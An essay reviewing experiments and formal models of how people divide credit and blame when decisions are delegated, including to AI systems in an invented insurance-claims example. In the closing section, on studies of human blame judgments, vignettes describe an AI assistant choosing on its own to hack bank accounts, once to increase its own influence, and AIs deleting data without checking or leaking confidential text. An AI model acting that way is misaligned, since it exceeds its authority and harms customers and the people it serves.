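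A delegator who picks a more capable delegate can therefore expect some credit if things go well, but almost none for choosing well if they don't. This is outcome bias again, here affecting rewards. The first investors seem to have understood at least part of this, because they delegated more often when the second investor's transfer exceeded their own by a larger amount.

### Wages and mosquito nets

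Economists have found similar patterns in experiments on pay. In a gift-exchange game, a worker receives a wage and then decides how much effort to make, which costs him something and benefits his employer. He can thank the employer for a high wage by making extra effort. Argenton and colleagues report that Charness (in 2004) and Maximiano and colleagues (in 2013) both found that workers made more effort after a high wage if the employer had set it herself than if she had delegated it. After a low wage, they made less effort if she had set it herself. Maximiano and colleagues found much the same when the wage-setter's own earnings rose with the employer's, which is closer to the position of a real manager.

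An earlier experiment by Charness (2000) compared wages set by a neutral person with wages set at random. Workers put in less effort for the same wage if a person had set it. As Bartling and Fischbacher summarise Charness's explanation, workers may feel entitled to a high wage from a third party, but after a random wage they can't avoid full responsibility for how the money is finally divided. Whatever the reason, a human intermediary seems to weaken gratitude in a way that chance doesn't, which agrees with the dictators' rewards in the die version.

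Even the wording of an offer to donate can affect how much credit the donor gets. In a separate study of donations of mosquito nets to pregnant women in Kenya, Coffman found that people rewarded the giving less when the charity's part in it was more prominent. The direct wording offered donors the chance to "purchase a mosquito net for a pregnant mother" through a charity. The indirect wording offered them the chance to give money to the same charity so that it could buy the nets. Either way, a donor paid $3.50 per net and the experimenters matched the money. The reward groups were small, with 42 people for the direct wording and 31 for the indirect one. But the charity was involved in both versions and the donor gave up nothing by involving it, so it's hard to see what could have reduced the credit except the added distance between the donor and the nets.

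### The last pair of hands

In all of these studies, the person who acts last also makes the decision. In *The Recency Bias in the Attribution of Credit and Blame*, Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera (2024) tested whether coming last matters on its own. Online evaluators watched a video in which three people built a Lego set one after another. The first and last builders each placed 40% of the pieces. The researchers had filmed each builder alone and joined the clips, and they told the evaluators this, so the evaluators had no good reason to think the last builder had sped up to rescue a slow team.

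Each evaluator then hired one of the builders, and earned $2 if that builder had finished the whole set in time when working alone. After a failure, 47% hired the first builder and only 14% the last. After a success, 36% hired the first and 40% the last, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers asked who was most responsible, 67% blamed the last builder for failure and 15% the first, but the two got similar credit for success (43% and 37%). Evaluators correctly judged that both had placed about the same number of pieces, so bad memory doesn't explain the difference in blame.

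A second study used real teams whose members knew how much time had passed. Evaluators were again much less likely to hire the last builder after a failure. They were also about 26 percentage points less likely to hire him after a success. Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera argue that this gap disappears once they account for how fast each builder worked. That reading is generous, because the estimated gap was still about 20 points and only became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Either way, evaluators didn't give the last builder extra credit for a success.

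The Lego studies involved no delegation, and no builder could settle the result alone, as a delegate can. But they suggest that people can blame someone because of their place in the sequence, while they may give credit only for a visible choice. This fits a 2022 voting experiment by Anselm and colleagues, described by Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera. People more often rewarded the voter whose vote secured a fair outcome, and gave less to supporters who voted after the outcome was settled.

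### Is credit the mirror image of blame?

Political scientists have mostly assumed that credit matters less than blame when politicians delegate decisions. In a 1986 paper on blame avoidance, Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit because of a negativity bias among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. In the same year, Vaubel argued that governments use the International Monetary Fund as a scapegoat because it can impose harsh conditions on borrowers when no single country wants to take responsibility for them.

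The nearly symmetrical results in the online game don't refute Weaver's argument, which is about how strongly people react to good and bad outcomes. The game mainly measures whom they react to. Voters could react twice as strongly to a tax rise as to a tax cut and still direct both reactions at whoever signed the bill.

The game is also poor evidence of how strongly delegation affects reward compared with punishment. Among the same kind of online participants, delegating reduced an unfair dictator's punishment by 0.96 points and a fair dictator's reward by 1.11 points. These effects are similar in size, but receivers could reward without giving up any points, whereas they had to give up their last point to punish after an unfair split. If both had required the same sacrifice, rewards might well have been smaller or punishments larger. Falling behind the players they rewarded was also a disadvantage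 for receivers, but it is probably easier to accept than ending up with nothing.

Eisenkopf and Fischbacher propose a different asymmetry, in which people give some weight to intentions and responsibility when they punish, but reward by a simple rule based on how much they received and who made the final choice. One explanation they offer is that a kind act may be a bid for a reward, whereas an unkind act is plainly unkind. The restricted version of the online game is evidence against their view, because receivers rewarded the dictator more when delegating was her only way to be kind. That game also had about 100 receivers, while Eisenkopf and Fischbacher had 30 trustees, which may have been too few to reveal a modest effect.

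There is good evidence that both credit and blame shift towards a delegate who makes a real choice, from the wage experiments as well as the dictator games. The evidence that they shift by the same amount is weak. Argenton and colleagues call delegation a double-edged sword because it moves credit as well as blame. Machiavelli's prince avoids losing the credit because he knows in advance which acts will please people and keeps those for himself. An insurance manager who hands over the whole queue of claims can't do that, so she gives up the thanks for the payouts along with the blame for the refusals.

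## How can each party's share of responsibility be calculated?

The receivers in these experiments divided credit and blame however they liked, but a company or court that wants to treat similar cases alike needs a rule. Along with their experiment, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring each player's responsibility by how much that player's move raised the probability of the outcome.

### A share of the rise in probability

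Suppose a receiver in the delegated dictator game believes that a fraction α of all dictators choose the unfair split themselves, a fraction δ delegate, and a fraction β of delegates choose the unfair split when given the decision. Before anyone moves, she therefore puts the probability of an unfair split at α + δβ. This probability becomes β if the dictator delegates, and 1 if the delegate then picks the unfair split.

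The dictator's move changed the probability by β − α − δβ, and the delegate's changed it by 1 − β. These add up to 1 − α − δβ, and each player's share is his or her part of that total:

- dictator's share = (β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ)
- delegate's share = (1 − β) / (1 − α − δβ)

If β is smaller than α + δβ, delegating made the unfair split less likely. The dictator's share is then zero and the delegate is fully responsible. A dictator who picks the unfair split herself is also fully responsible, because nobody else made that split more likely.

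In the main Zurich game, 6 of 36 dictators chose the unfair split themselves and 20 delegated the choice, and 8 of the 20 delegates chose the unfair split. The probability of an unfair split was therefore 0.39 (14 of 36) before a dictator acted. Delegating raised it to 0.40, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it to 1. Delegating accounts for about 0.01 of the total rise of 0.61, so the dictator's share of the responsibility is about 2%.

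The dictator's share is small because delegating hardly changed what the receivers could expect. It would rise to 70% if everyone knew that delegates chose the unfair split 90% of the time and dictators behaved as before. The two players are equally responsible when β equals (1 + α) / (2 − δ), which is 0.81 with the Zurich figures.

Less appealingly, the formula also assigns people less responsibility when others already expect them to behave badly. If nobody had expected dictators to choose the unfair split themselves, α would have been zero and the same delegation would have given her a share of 23%. A dictator whom everyone already considers greedy can delegate and bear no responsibility.

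Bartling and Fischbacher add three more rules. They assign no share to chance, so any increase in probability that comes from a die roll doesn't count towards the total. Nobody is responsible for an outcome that didn't happen. And if the receiver is unsure what to believe about the players, she works out the shares under each possible belief and averages them.

### How well the formula fits the points

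The next table compares the dictator's calculated share of responsibility with her share of the punishment after an unfair delegated result. The calculations use the choices players actually made.

| Version | Chance of an unfair split before anyone moves | Chance after she delegates | Her calculated share | Her part of the points taken from the two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main game | 39% | 40% | 2% | 25% |
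| Dictator can't choose the unfair split | 50% | 64% | 29% | 35% |
| Ten rounds | 57% | 46% | 0% | 22% |
| Online punishment game | 47% | 24% | 0% | 37% |
| Delegation to a die | 49% | 40% | 0% | 81% |

The formula correctly gives most of the blame to the human delegate in the first four versions. It also correctly gives the restricted dictator a larger share than the dictator in the main game. But it gives the dictator too little every time.

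Some of the gap may not reflect responsibility. Second players lost 0.75 points even when they made no choice. If that loss is treated as a background level and subtracted from both players' losses, the dictator's share falls to 15% in the main game and 27% in the restricted one. The 27% is close to the calculated 29%, although nobody measured the background level in the restricted game. The 15% is still far above the calculated 2%.

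The formula works worst when a dictator lets a die choose the split. The die was less likely to produce an unfair split than a typical dictator, so the formula gives the dictator who rolled it no responsibility. Chance can't be responsible either, which leaves nobody responsible. Receivers plainly disagreed, and took 2.98 points from the dictator.

Bartling and Fischbacher's own test came out better, partly because they used beliefs instead of actual choices. They paid 32 people who hadn't played the game to guess how often players made each choice. Averaging over these people's beliefs gave the delegating dictator 2% in the main game, 20% in the restricted one and 50% with the die. (The last figure doesn't mean that anyone considered her half responsible. Half of the guessers held beliefs that cleared her completely and the other half held beliefs that made her fully responsible.)

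On their own, these responsibility shares explained 42% of the variation in the punishment points that receivers assigned to each player in each situation. A measure of unequal payoffs explained 21%, a measure of unkind intentions 29%, and the two multiplied together 37%. A model combining all of these measures explained 43%, so the rival measures added very little to what responsibility already explained.

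This is good evidence for the general idea that people punish whoever they hold responsible. It is weaker evidence for the formula itself, since in most of the situations any sensible measure would give the same answer, such as zero for everybody after a fair split. Bartling and Fischbacher report that they got the same results when they replaced the guesses with uniform beliefs. That makes the conclusion more robust, but it suggests that the exact probabilities mattered little. The fitted model also predicts that the dictator who delegated in the main game would lose only about 0.5 points, when she actually lost 1.31.

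The experiment in which the delegate could choose only between two unfair splits is a harder test. In that experiment β is 1, so the delegate's share is zero and the dictator's is 100%. Receivers still punished the delegate for the choice, and they punished the dictator less than if she had made it herself.

### The same formula for credit

Argenton and colleagues reversed the formula to calculate who had raised the probability of a fair split. They compared these shares of responsibility with 2,620 reward decisions by 403 receivers. A player with no responsibility for the outcome got an estimated 2.10 points. Full responsibility for a fair split added 1.09 points, and full responsibility for an unfair one subtracted 1.32. The standard errors are about 0.1 each, so the difference is only weak evidence that blame was stronger than credit.

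The test is less demanding than it looks because the calculated shares were all 0 or 1 except in the restricted version, so the analysis mostly confirms that receivers reward the final decider. In the restricted version, the dictator's calculated share of the credit for a fair delegated choice was 47%. If only rewards above 2.10 points count as credit, she received about 40% in that version and about 3% in the main game, where her calculated share was zero. The formula therefore seems to fit credit rather better than blame, though another baseline would change these figures.

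Even the delegating dictator's share of zero is debatable. For α, Argenton and colleagues used the fraction of fair choices among dictators who kept the decision (63%), but the formula requires the fraction among all dictators (53%), which raises her share to about 7%. They also gave full credit to any dictator whose die came up fair. Under the original formula, she gets credit only if rolling the die made a fair split more likely. In their experiment, rolling it barely changed the probability, so tiny changes in belief would move her from no credit to full credit.

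### Adding a reviewer

Neither experiment had an overseer, but the formula works for any number of moves, so one can extend it to the insurance chain using invented numbers. Suppose the manager refuses 2% of valid claims when she decides them herself. The AI agent proposes to refuse 10% of valid claims, and a human reviewer catches 80% of those errors. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, the manager is equally likely to delegate a claim or keep it.

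The customer with a valid claim starts with a 2% chance of a wrongful refusal. Delegating the decision to the AI doesn't change this, because the reviewer stops most of the AI's errors. When the AI proposes to refuse her claim, the chance rises to 20%, and when the reviewer lets the refusal through, it rises to 100%. The AI caused 18 percentage points of the rise and the reviewer caused 80.

Now replace him with a reviewer who catches only 10% of the errors. The customer starts with a 5.5% chance of a wrongful refusal, which rises to 9% with delegation, to 90% with the AI's proposal and to 100% with the reviewer's approval. These are the resulting shares (the second column adds up to 101% because of rounding):

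| Party | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0% | 4% |
| AI agent | 18% | 86% |
| Reviewer | 82% | 11% |
| Manager, if the AI counts as chance | 0% | 26% |
| Reviewer, if the AI counts as chance | 100% | 74% |

The better reviewer gets a much larger share of the responsibility because his miss does more to raise the customer's chance of losing her money. He will probably catch an error that reaches him, so she is still fairly safe until he approves it. The other reviewer is so unlikely to catch it that she is already almost certain to lose her money when the file reaches him.

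The better reviewer misses fewer errors but still bears more blame in total, because his share of the blame for each one is larger. Out of 1,000 valid claims, the AI proposes to refuse 100. The better reviewer lets 20 of these refusals through and the worse one lets 90 through. Multiplying each number by that reviewer's share gives the better reviewer the equivalent of full blame for about 16 refusals and the worse one about 10. The better reviewer would have to catch roughly 90% of errors before his total fell to his colleague's level.

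The formula can be fair if the catch rates reflect what each reviewer was able to do. Some errors can't be seen in the file, and a reviewer shouldn't answer for those. The formula is much harder to defend if the second reviewer catches few errors because he doesn't read the files. It compares his behaviour with what people have learned to expect of him, so a reviewer who approves everything will eventually have a share of zero.

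*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of causation that takes account of what is normal, which Halpern says is well known to affect what people call a cause. "Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and for blame the second meaning seems better. An evaluator could use the catch rate a careful reviewer would achieve in the same conditions. If that rate is 80%, the reviewer who doesn't read the files gets 82% of the blame for each refusal, the same share as a careful colleague who makes a mistake.

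However, the manager may have created these conditions. Suppose that careful reviewers catch 80% of errors when they have enough time, and that her quota cuts this to 10%. If people expected her to allow enough time, setting the quota raised the chance of a wrongful refusal from 2% to 9%. If that counts as one of her moves, she bears 7% of the responsibility, or 41% if the AI counts as chance. Her share therefore depends heavily on which of her decisions the evaluator includes.

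Each party's share depends even more on how the evaluator classifies the AI. Bartling and Fischbacher leave out chance because they think only people can be responsible, and someone who thinks software can't be responsible either would leave out the AI too. The AI's share then goes to the humans, since the formula always divides all of the responsibility among the remaining players who raised the probability. The better reviewer gets 100% of the blame for an error that the AI made first. One could instead leave the AI's 18% unassigned, as the Zurich receivers seem to have done with some of the blame when the die was unfair.

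### When either of two reviewers would have been enough

Requiring shares to add up to a fixed total also causes problems when several people make the same mistake. Suppose an AI's refusal takes effect if either of two reviewers approves it, and both do. Each can truthfully say that withholding their own approval would have changed nothing.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) bases a party's degree of responsibility on how many other things would have had to be different before that party's action became decisive. If that number is N, the degree is 1/(N + 1), and it is zero if the action was not a cause at all. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner was decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 win, five other people would have had to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

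The AI has a degree of responsibility of 1, since the insurance would not have been refused without its proposal. Each reviewer has a degree of 1/2, because their approval would have been decisive if the other reviewer had objected. The degrees can add up to more than 1, in this case 2, because they are not shares of a total.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does produce shares. It is based on how often each party completes the set of actions needed for the outcome, counted across every order in which the parties could act. With three parties, there are six possible orders. The AI completes the set in four of them, whenever it isn't first. Each reviewer completes it in only one, when the AI acts first and that reviewer acts second.

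| Party | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 1 | 2/3 |
| First reviewer | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second reviewer | 1/2 | 1/6 |

If the rules required both reviewers to approve, each of the three parties would have a degree of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3. The Shapley value is more useful to someone who has a fixed bill to divide, such as a court awarding damages. The degree of responsibility is more useful for finding out who could have prevented the harm, and how much help they would have needed. Chockler and Halpern also suggest using it to look for weak points in a design, since a component with a degree of 1 has no backup. (They prove that calculating it exactly is very hard in general, so it may not be practical for systems with many interacting parts.)

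Bartling and Fischbacher's formula gives a third answer, which depends on who reviewed the file first. Once the first reviewer approves the refusal, it is certain, so the second reviewer can't raise its probability and bears no responsibility. It is hard to see why he should escape blame for the same carelessness just because he opened the file an hour later.

### A test with decisive and redundant people

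In *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, Engl (2022) tested how people judge redundant contributors. He described two people who both chose the option that could bring about an event, then asked 99 participants in Cologne how responsible one of them was. When the event required both people, 58% of participants called that person "very" responsible, compared with 35% when either person would have been enough. But only 6% said a redundant person was not responsible at all.

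Participants evidently treated redundancy as a partial excuse, as Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts. The Shapley value is 1/2 for each person in both situations, so it predicts no difference. The result counts less against the Shapley value because nobody asked the participants to divide up a total. Participants earned €6 if they gave the most common answer in their session, so they were reporting what they thought others would say, which could differ from their own view.

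Engl builds a broader theory on Chockler and Halpern's measure. One part concerns whether a person's choice turned out to be decisive, and the other concerns how likely it was to be decisive when the person made it. In a second scenario, an event occurred only if two people happened to choose the same option. The choices and the result were the same in both versions, but 88% of the 60 participants called the first person "very" responsible when the other person had been 90% likely to pick the matching option, compared with 27% when the match had been only 10% likely.

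In a third scenario, one person caused the event before the other had a chance to act. Of the 39 participants, 87% considered that person "very" responsible if the other would probably have prevented the event, but only 41% did if the other would probably have caused it anyway. People therefore seem to partly accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

Engl criticizes Bartling and Fischbacher's formula for forcing the shares to add up to one, leaving out chance, and giving no responsibility to people who do what everyone was certain they would do, even if their action was decisive.

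Engl's alternative accounts fairly well for delegation to a person. A dictator whose delegate chooses an unfair split is fully responsible looking back, because she could have chosen the fair split herself. Looking forward, she created a 40% chance of an unfair split. Engl gives the backward-looking and forward-looking measures equal weight in his applications, so her responsibility for the unfair split is 0.7. She also gets some credit for the 60% chance of a fair split, which is worth 0.3 when weighted by half, so her net score is 0.4. A dictator who picks the unfair split herself scores 1. If punishment rises in proportion to the score, the theory predicts that the first dictator will receive 40% as much punishment as the second. The Zurich receivers gave her 31% as much.

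The same calculation gives a dictator the same score for rolling a die with a 40% chance of an unfair result. But she received 64% as much punishment as she did for an openly unfair choice. Treating chance like another player was therefore a mistake in this case, and neither theory gets both cases right.

The two theories also disagree about reviewers. In Engl's theory, anyone who could have stopped the refusal at the last step is fully responsible for it, so a careful reviewer gets the same score as one who doesn't read the files. A better reviewer instead lowers the scores of the manager and the AI, because their moves were then less likely to end in a wrongful refusal. This removes the penalty for being good at the job, but a reviewer who had 72 seconds to read a policy is still fully responsible.

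### What a party knew, and what it could have done

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, and define a party's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given what it believed before acting. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

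If a reviewer approves an AI's refusals without reading them and thinks that one in ten is wrong, his degree of blame for each approval is 1/10, whether or not the customer loses her money. This measure avoids outcome bias, but it also assigns him no blame if he sincerely believes that the AI never makes mistakes.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the same problem with the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for the patient's death is zero if it is calculated from his actual beliefs, but high if calculated from what he would have known had he read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. They point out that legal theories have used both standards, as well as a third based on what the person believed afterwards. The choice of standard can't be made mathematically, and most of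 the argument in a real dispute would probably be about that.

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that these definitions still ignore a person's intentions and alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines a degree of blameworthiness that depends on what the agent believed and what they would have had to give up to avoid the harm. It treats intention separately. A footnote adds that blameworthiness in this sense roughly matches what the psychologist Bernard Weiner calls "responsibility", and that blameworthiness together with intention roughly matches what he calls "blame".

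This measure comes closer than the others to the ordinary judgment about the insurance manager. The reviewer could have prevented the wrongful refusal only by reading policies slowly and missing his quota, perhaps at the risk of his job. The manager could have prevented it by hiring a second reviewer. He had told her about the problem twice, so her beliefs were more accurate than most delegators', and hiring someone would have been a smaller sacrifice for her than missing the quota would have been for him.

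But someone has to find out what each party believed, estimate how burdensome the alternatives would have been, and decide how much burden is a good enough excuse. The company's records could provide the AI's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate, which are most of the inputs to the probability formula. They are much less likely to show what the manager was thinking when she set the quota.

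## Are AI delegates credited and blamed like people or like devices?

In the Zurich experiments, a human delegate protected the dictator from punishment much better than a die did. An AI system can weigh options and choose one, as a person does, but like a die, it owns nothing that a victim could take away as punishment.

An AI's effect on how much people blame the delegator is also separate from how much they blame the AI. An AI could spare an insurance manager some of the blame for a wrongful refusal without being blamed itself, much as the die seemed to do for the dictator. Several experiments on AI measure only one of these effects, so results that appear to conflict are sometimes measurements of different things.

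### A machine that makes honest mistakes

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) used real money to measure what happens to the delegator. At a German university, 149 participants each had five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room and showed participants its record, so nobody had reason to think the machine was better.

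The computer then picked one of the ten answers at random, and a third person earned extra money if it was correct. That person could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 points, worth €4. As in Zurich, people stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation. These are the average changes to the decider's pay, in points:

| Available delegate | Result | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated |
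|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Success | +20.28 | +20.94 |
| Person | Failure | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Algorithm | Success | +23.78 | +27.00 |
| Algorithm | Failure | +8.53 | +12.96 |

Even deciders who failed received a reward on average, so punishment in this game mostly meant a smaller reward. After a failure, deciders who had relied on another person got about 1 point more than those who had used their own answers, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had relied on the algorithm got 4.43 points more, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

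The evidence for that comparison is weak. One difference was significant and the other was not, but the paper reports no test of whether the two differ. Its p-values imply a gap between them of about 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so chance could easily have produced it. Deciders who used the algorithm also got 3.22 points more after a success. That difference wasn't significant either, but it is nearly as large as the one after a failure, so some participants may have approved of using the algorithm whatever the outcome.

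The human delegate also gave surprisingly little protection compared with the one in Zurich. The most likely reason is that the third person couldn't reduce the delegate's pay, and so couldn't punish him instead of the delegator. The delegate had also got a puzzle wrong before anyone relied on his answer, rather than made a selfish choice. The game therefore gives modest evidence that a machine protects a delegator at least as well as a person does when the failure is an honest mistake, but no evidence about whether people blame the machine.

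### Who chose to rob the bank?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to rate the human and the AI separately. In their story, a man asks a widely used AI assistant to "generate money quickly". The assistant works out by itself that the best way is to hack into hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions.

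The 50 participants in the first study rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and Henry's at 45. They also saw the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80 against 42) and as better able to foresee them (68 against 38). They mentioned intent or foresight in 26% of their explanations, the AI's autonomy in 20% and a broken norm in 18%.

So far the AI looks much like a human delegate. In the second study, about 160 people read one of three versions of the story. They blamed the AI more than Henry when he asked only for money, as in the first study (74 versus 50), but blamed Henry more when he ordered the hacking himself (87 versus 47).

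In the third version, Henry tells the AI about his political ambitions and his wish to raise money for a campaign, but asks for nothing. The AI decides that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank. Participants rated the AI's blame at 73 and Henry's at 49, almost exactly the same as when he had asked for money. Their ratings depended heavily on whether the AI had chosen the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made no measurable difference.

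Henry's rating of 49 in that last version is hard to take at face value, since he only talked about his plans. Some of it may be a background level of blame for anyone involved, like the points that Zurich receivers took from second players who had chosen nothing. It is also close to the middle of the scale, which unsure participants tend to choose. The differences between versions are probably more reliable than the individual ratings.

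Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. This allows a direct comparison between a human and an AI in the same position:

| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank, and did it | 94 | 74 |

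The AI got between 20 and 40 points less than a human in every role, and the gap was largest for following orders. A human who hacked on orders got only 7 points less than a human who chose to do it, whereas the same difference for an AI was 26 points. People apparently think a human can refuse an order and an AI practically can't. Companies now train their AI systems to refuse many requests of this kind, so that belief may be out of date. In an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, where both parties were human, participants generally saw the one who carried out the instruction as the main cause of the harm.

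The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the group that read the swapped stories was about seven years older on average. A story in which an AI sends a man to rob a bank is also stranger than one in which a man sends an AI. But a gap of 20 to 40 points is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

Even a basic AI assistant seems to attract more blame than an ordinary device. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people hold such assistants partly responsible, along with their human users, even though they regard the assistants as tools. According to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, participants did not split responsibility this way when the user had an instrument without AI.

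### More companies and more parts

Carro and Lagnado's fourth study added the AI system's developer to the story. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had found in safety tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where he asked only for money, the developer had skipped the tests.

Participants judged the developer to be a major cause in both cases. When Henry ordered the hacking, they blamed him more than the developer, but thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm. They gave similar ratings whether the developer skipped the tests or ignored their results, which is a little surprising, since a company that ignores a warning knows more about the danger than one that never tested.

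Adding a developer to the stories reduced the blame people gave Henry but hardly reduced the blame they gave the AI. This was clearest when Henry had asked only for money, even though the new version of that story also said he had left the system unsupervised, which should have increased his blame. Carro and Lagnado infer that adding another person changes how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI.

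The fifth study suggests that adding a second machine can also reduce the blame placed on the human. The story divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and an agentic tool, which logged in to the accounts and moved the money. When Henry had ordered the hacking, the split changed very little. When he had asked only for money, the blame ratings were 79 for the tool, 70 for the language model and 28 for Henry. Henry's rating was 50 in the version with a single AI.

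Henry did exactly the same thing in both versions. Nobody told participants to divide a fixed amount of blame, so they could have blamed him just as much when there were more parties. Listing more parties seems to make each human among them look less important. If that result holds up, a company could reduce the blame on its staff by describing one piece of software as several.

Among parties of the same kind, the one that acted last got more of the blame, both for people in the games and for the two components here. However, the tool's blame rating was only about 9 points higher than the language model's, and the difference disappeared when both were following Henry's orders.

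### An AI on the team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite effect. Across four studies with 1,801 participants, working with an AI increased the share of responsibility that people gave to the human.

Participants read about a bank employee who processes loans in a pair, either with a colleague or with an AI system. An internal audit then finds that the pair made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story indicates which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100. In some versions, they imagined being the employee.

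| Study and viewpoint | Human's share with an AI | Human's share with a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, self | 48 | 41 |
| Study 2, observer, serious harm | 65 | 51 |
| Study 2, observer, minor harm | 65 | 54 |
| Study 3, self | 59 | 48 |
| Study 4, observer | 64 | 55 |
| Study 4, self | 56 | 45 |

The effect went in the same direction in every study, which makes up for some of the studies' weaknesses, such as the lack of preregistration. People still assigned the AI at least a third of the responsibility each time, and slightly more than half in the first study. Opinions also varied more about the AI. In the first study, the standard deviation of the answers was 33 points with an AI partner and 24 with a human one, perhaps because most people split the responsibility roughly evenly with a colleague but disagreed about what to do with a machine.

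Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. Participants rated the human as having more freedom to act than the AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect in the second study (5.3 of 12.2 points). Ratings of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect. However, participants rated autonomy just after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to justify their earlier answers. Carro and Lagnado's experiments are better evidence that autonomy matters, because they varied the AI's autonomy and found that blame shifted as a result.

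People who imagined themselves in the job took about 9 points less responsibility than observers gave to an employee, but this happened with human colleagues as well as with AI. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023), however, reports that people hold AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. The two results are hard to combine because participants in the loan studies had only read that they were on a team that made a mistake, and it is easy to accept responsibility for something one hasn't done.

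An AI can also advise a human who makes the final decision. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes tests of this arrangement with scenarios about courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare in which the result suggested racial bias. Advice from an AI reduced the responsibility people assigned to the human decision-maker about as much as advice from another person did, even though people expected the algorithm to be less accurate in such matters.

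This is compatible with most of what Nyilasy and colleagues found, because the comparisons differ. The MIT researchers compared a human who had AI input with one who decided alone, while the loan studies compared a human who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner. An AI could easily reduce the responsibility of a human who would otherwise have all of it, but reduce it less than a human colleague would. However, the AI adviser reduced responsibility as much as the human adviser did, which doesn't fit this explanation. Perhaps an adviser's freedom to choose matters less than a teammate's because an adviser, human or AI, leaves the decision to someone else.

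### When the AI can't be at fault

A participant who gives an AI 78 out of 100 for blame doesn't have to decide what should follow. In court, somebody has to pay, and an AI system has no money and is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide 100% of the fault in accidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI and, at first, the AI itself.

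Only 36% of participants gave the AI any fault in at least one of their two cases, and it received some in a quarter of all allocations. This is far less blame than the AI got in Carro and Lagnado's study, probably because these participants had been trained to apply a legal definition of fault, based on what a party exercising reasonable care would have done. Some did apply that definition to software. One gave an AI the most blame because it had deleted business data without checking with anyone. Another gave an AI some fault for revealing confidential text but said it was up to the company to teach it not to.

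Participants assigned fault to the AI much more often in the two cases where the company had also contributed to the accident (40% and 37% of allocations) than in the two where the company had not (16% and 10%). Some participants may therefore have thought of the AI and its company as a single wrongdoer.

The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the 100% again. Three participants happened to start with identical figures for a case in which an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI that leaked it. They ended up in very different places:

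| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, later | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another, later | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The last, later | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In the first of the later answers, the company takes on the AI's whole share. In the second, the other three parties' shares stay in the same proportions as before. In the third, the company's share falls, even though the three parties now have more fault to divide, and the difference goes to the user and the author. If the author had lost $100,000, a court that deducts the victim's share of fault would have awarded her $90,000 before the change and $75,000 after it.

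Of the 97 allocations that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) moved at least part of the AI's share to someone other than the company, which Nguyen and colleagues call "blame leakage". The extra fault went to the user alone in 31 of these, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. But the 71 include people who kept the old proportions among the other parties, which is not really a decision to spare the company. When only fault the user or victim gained beyond those proportions is counted, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 allocations (27%). Thirteen of these favoured the company at the user's expense, ten at the victim's and three at the expense of both.

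Even the lower figure needs caution, because no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. Ordinary second thoughts may therefore explain some of the changes. Participants also had little reason to assign the company the AI's share of the fault in the two cases where the company had done nothing to cause the accident. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that blame for an AI automatically passes to the company behind it.

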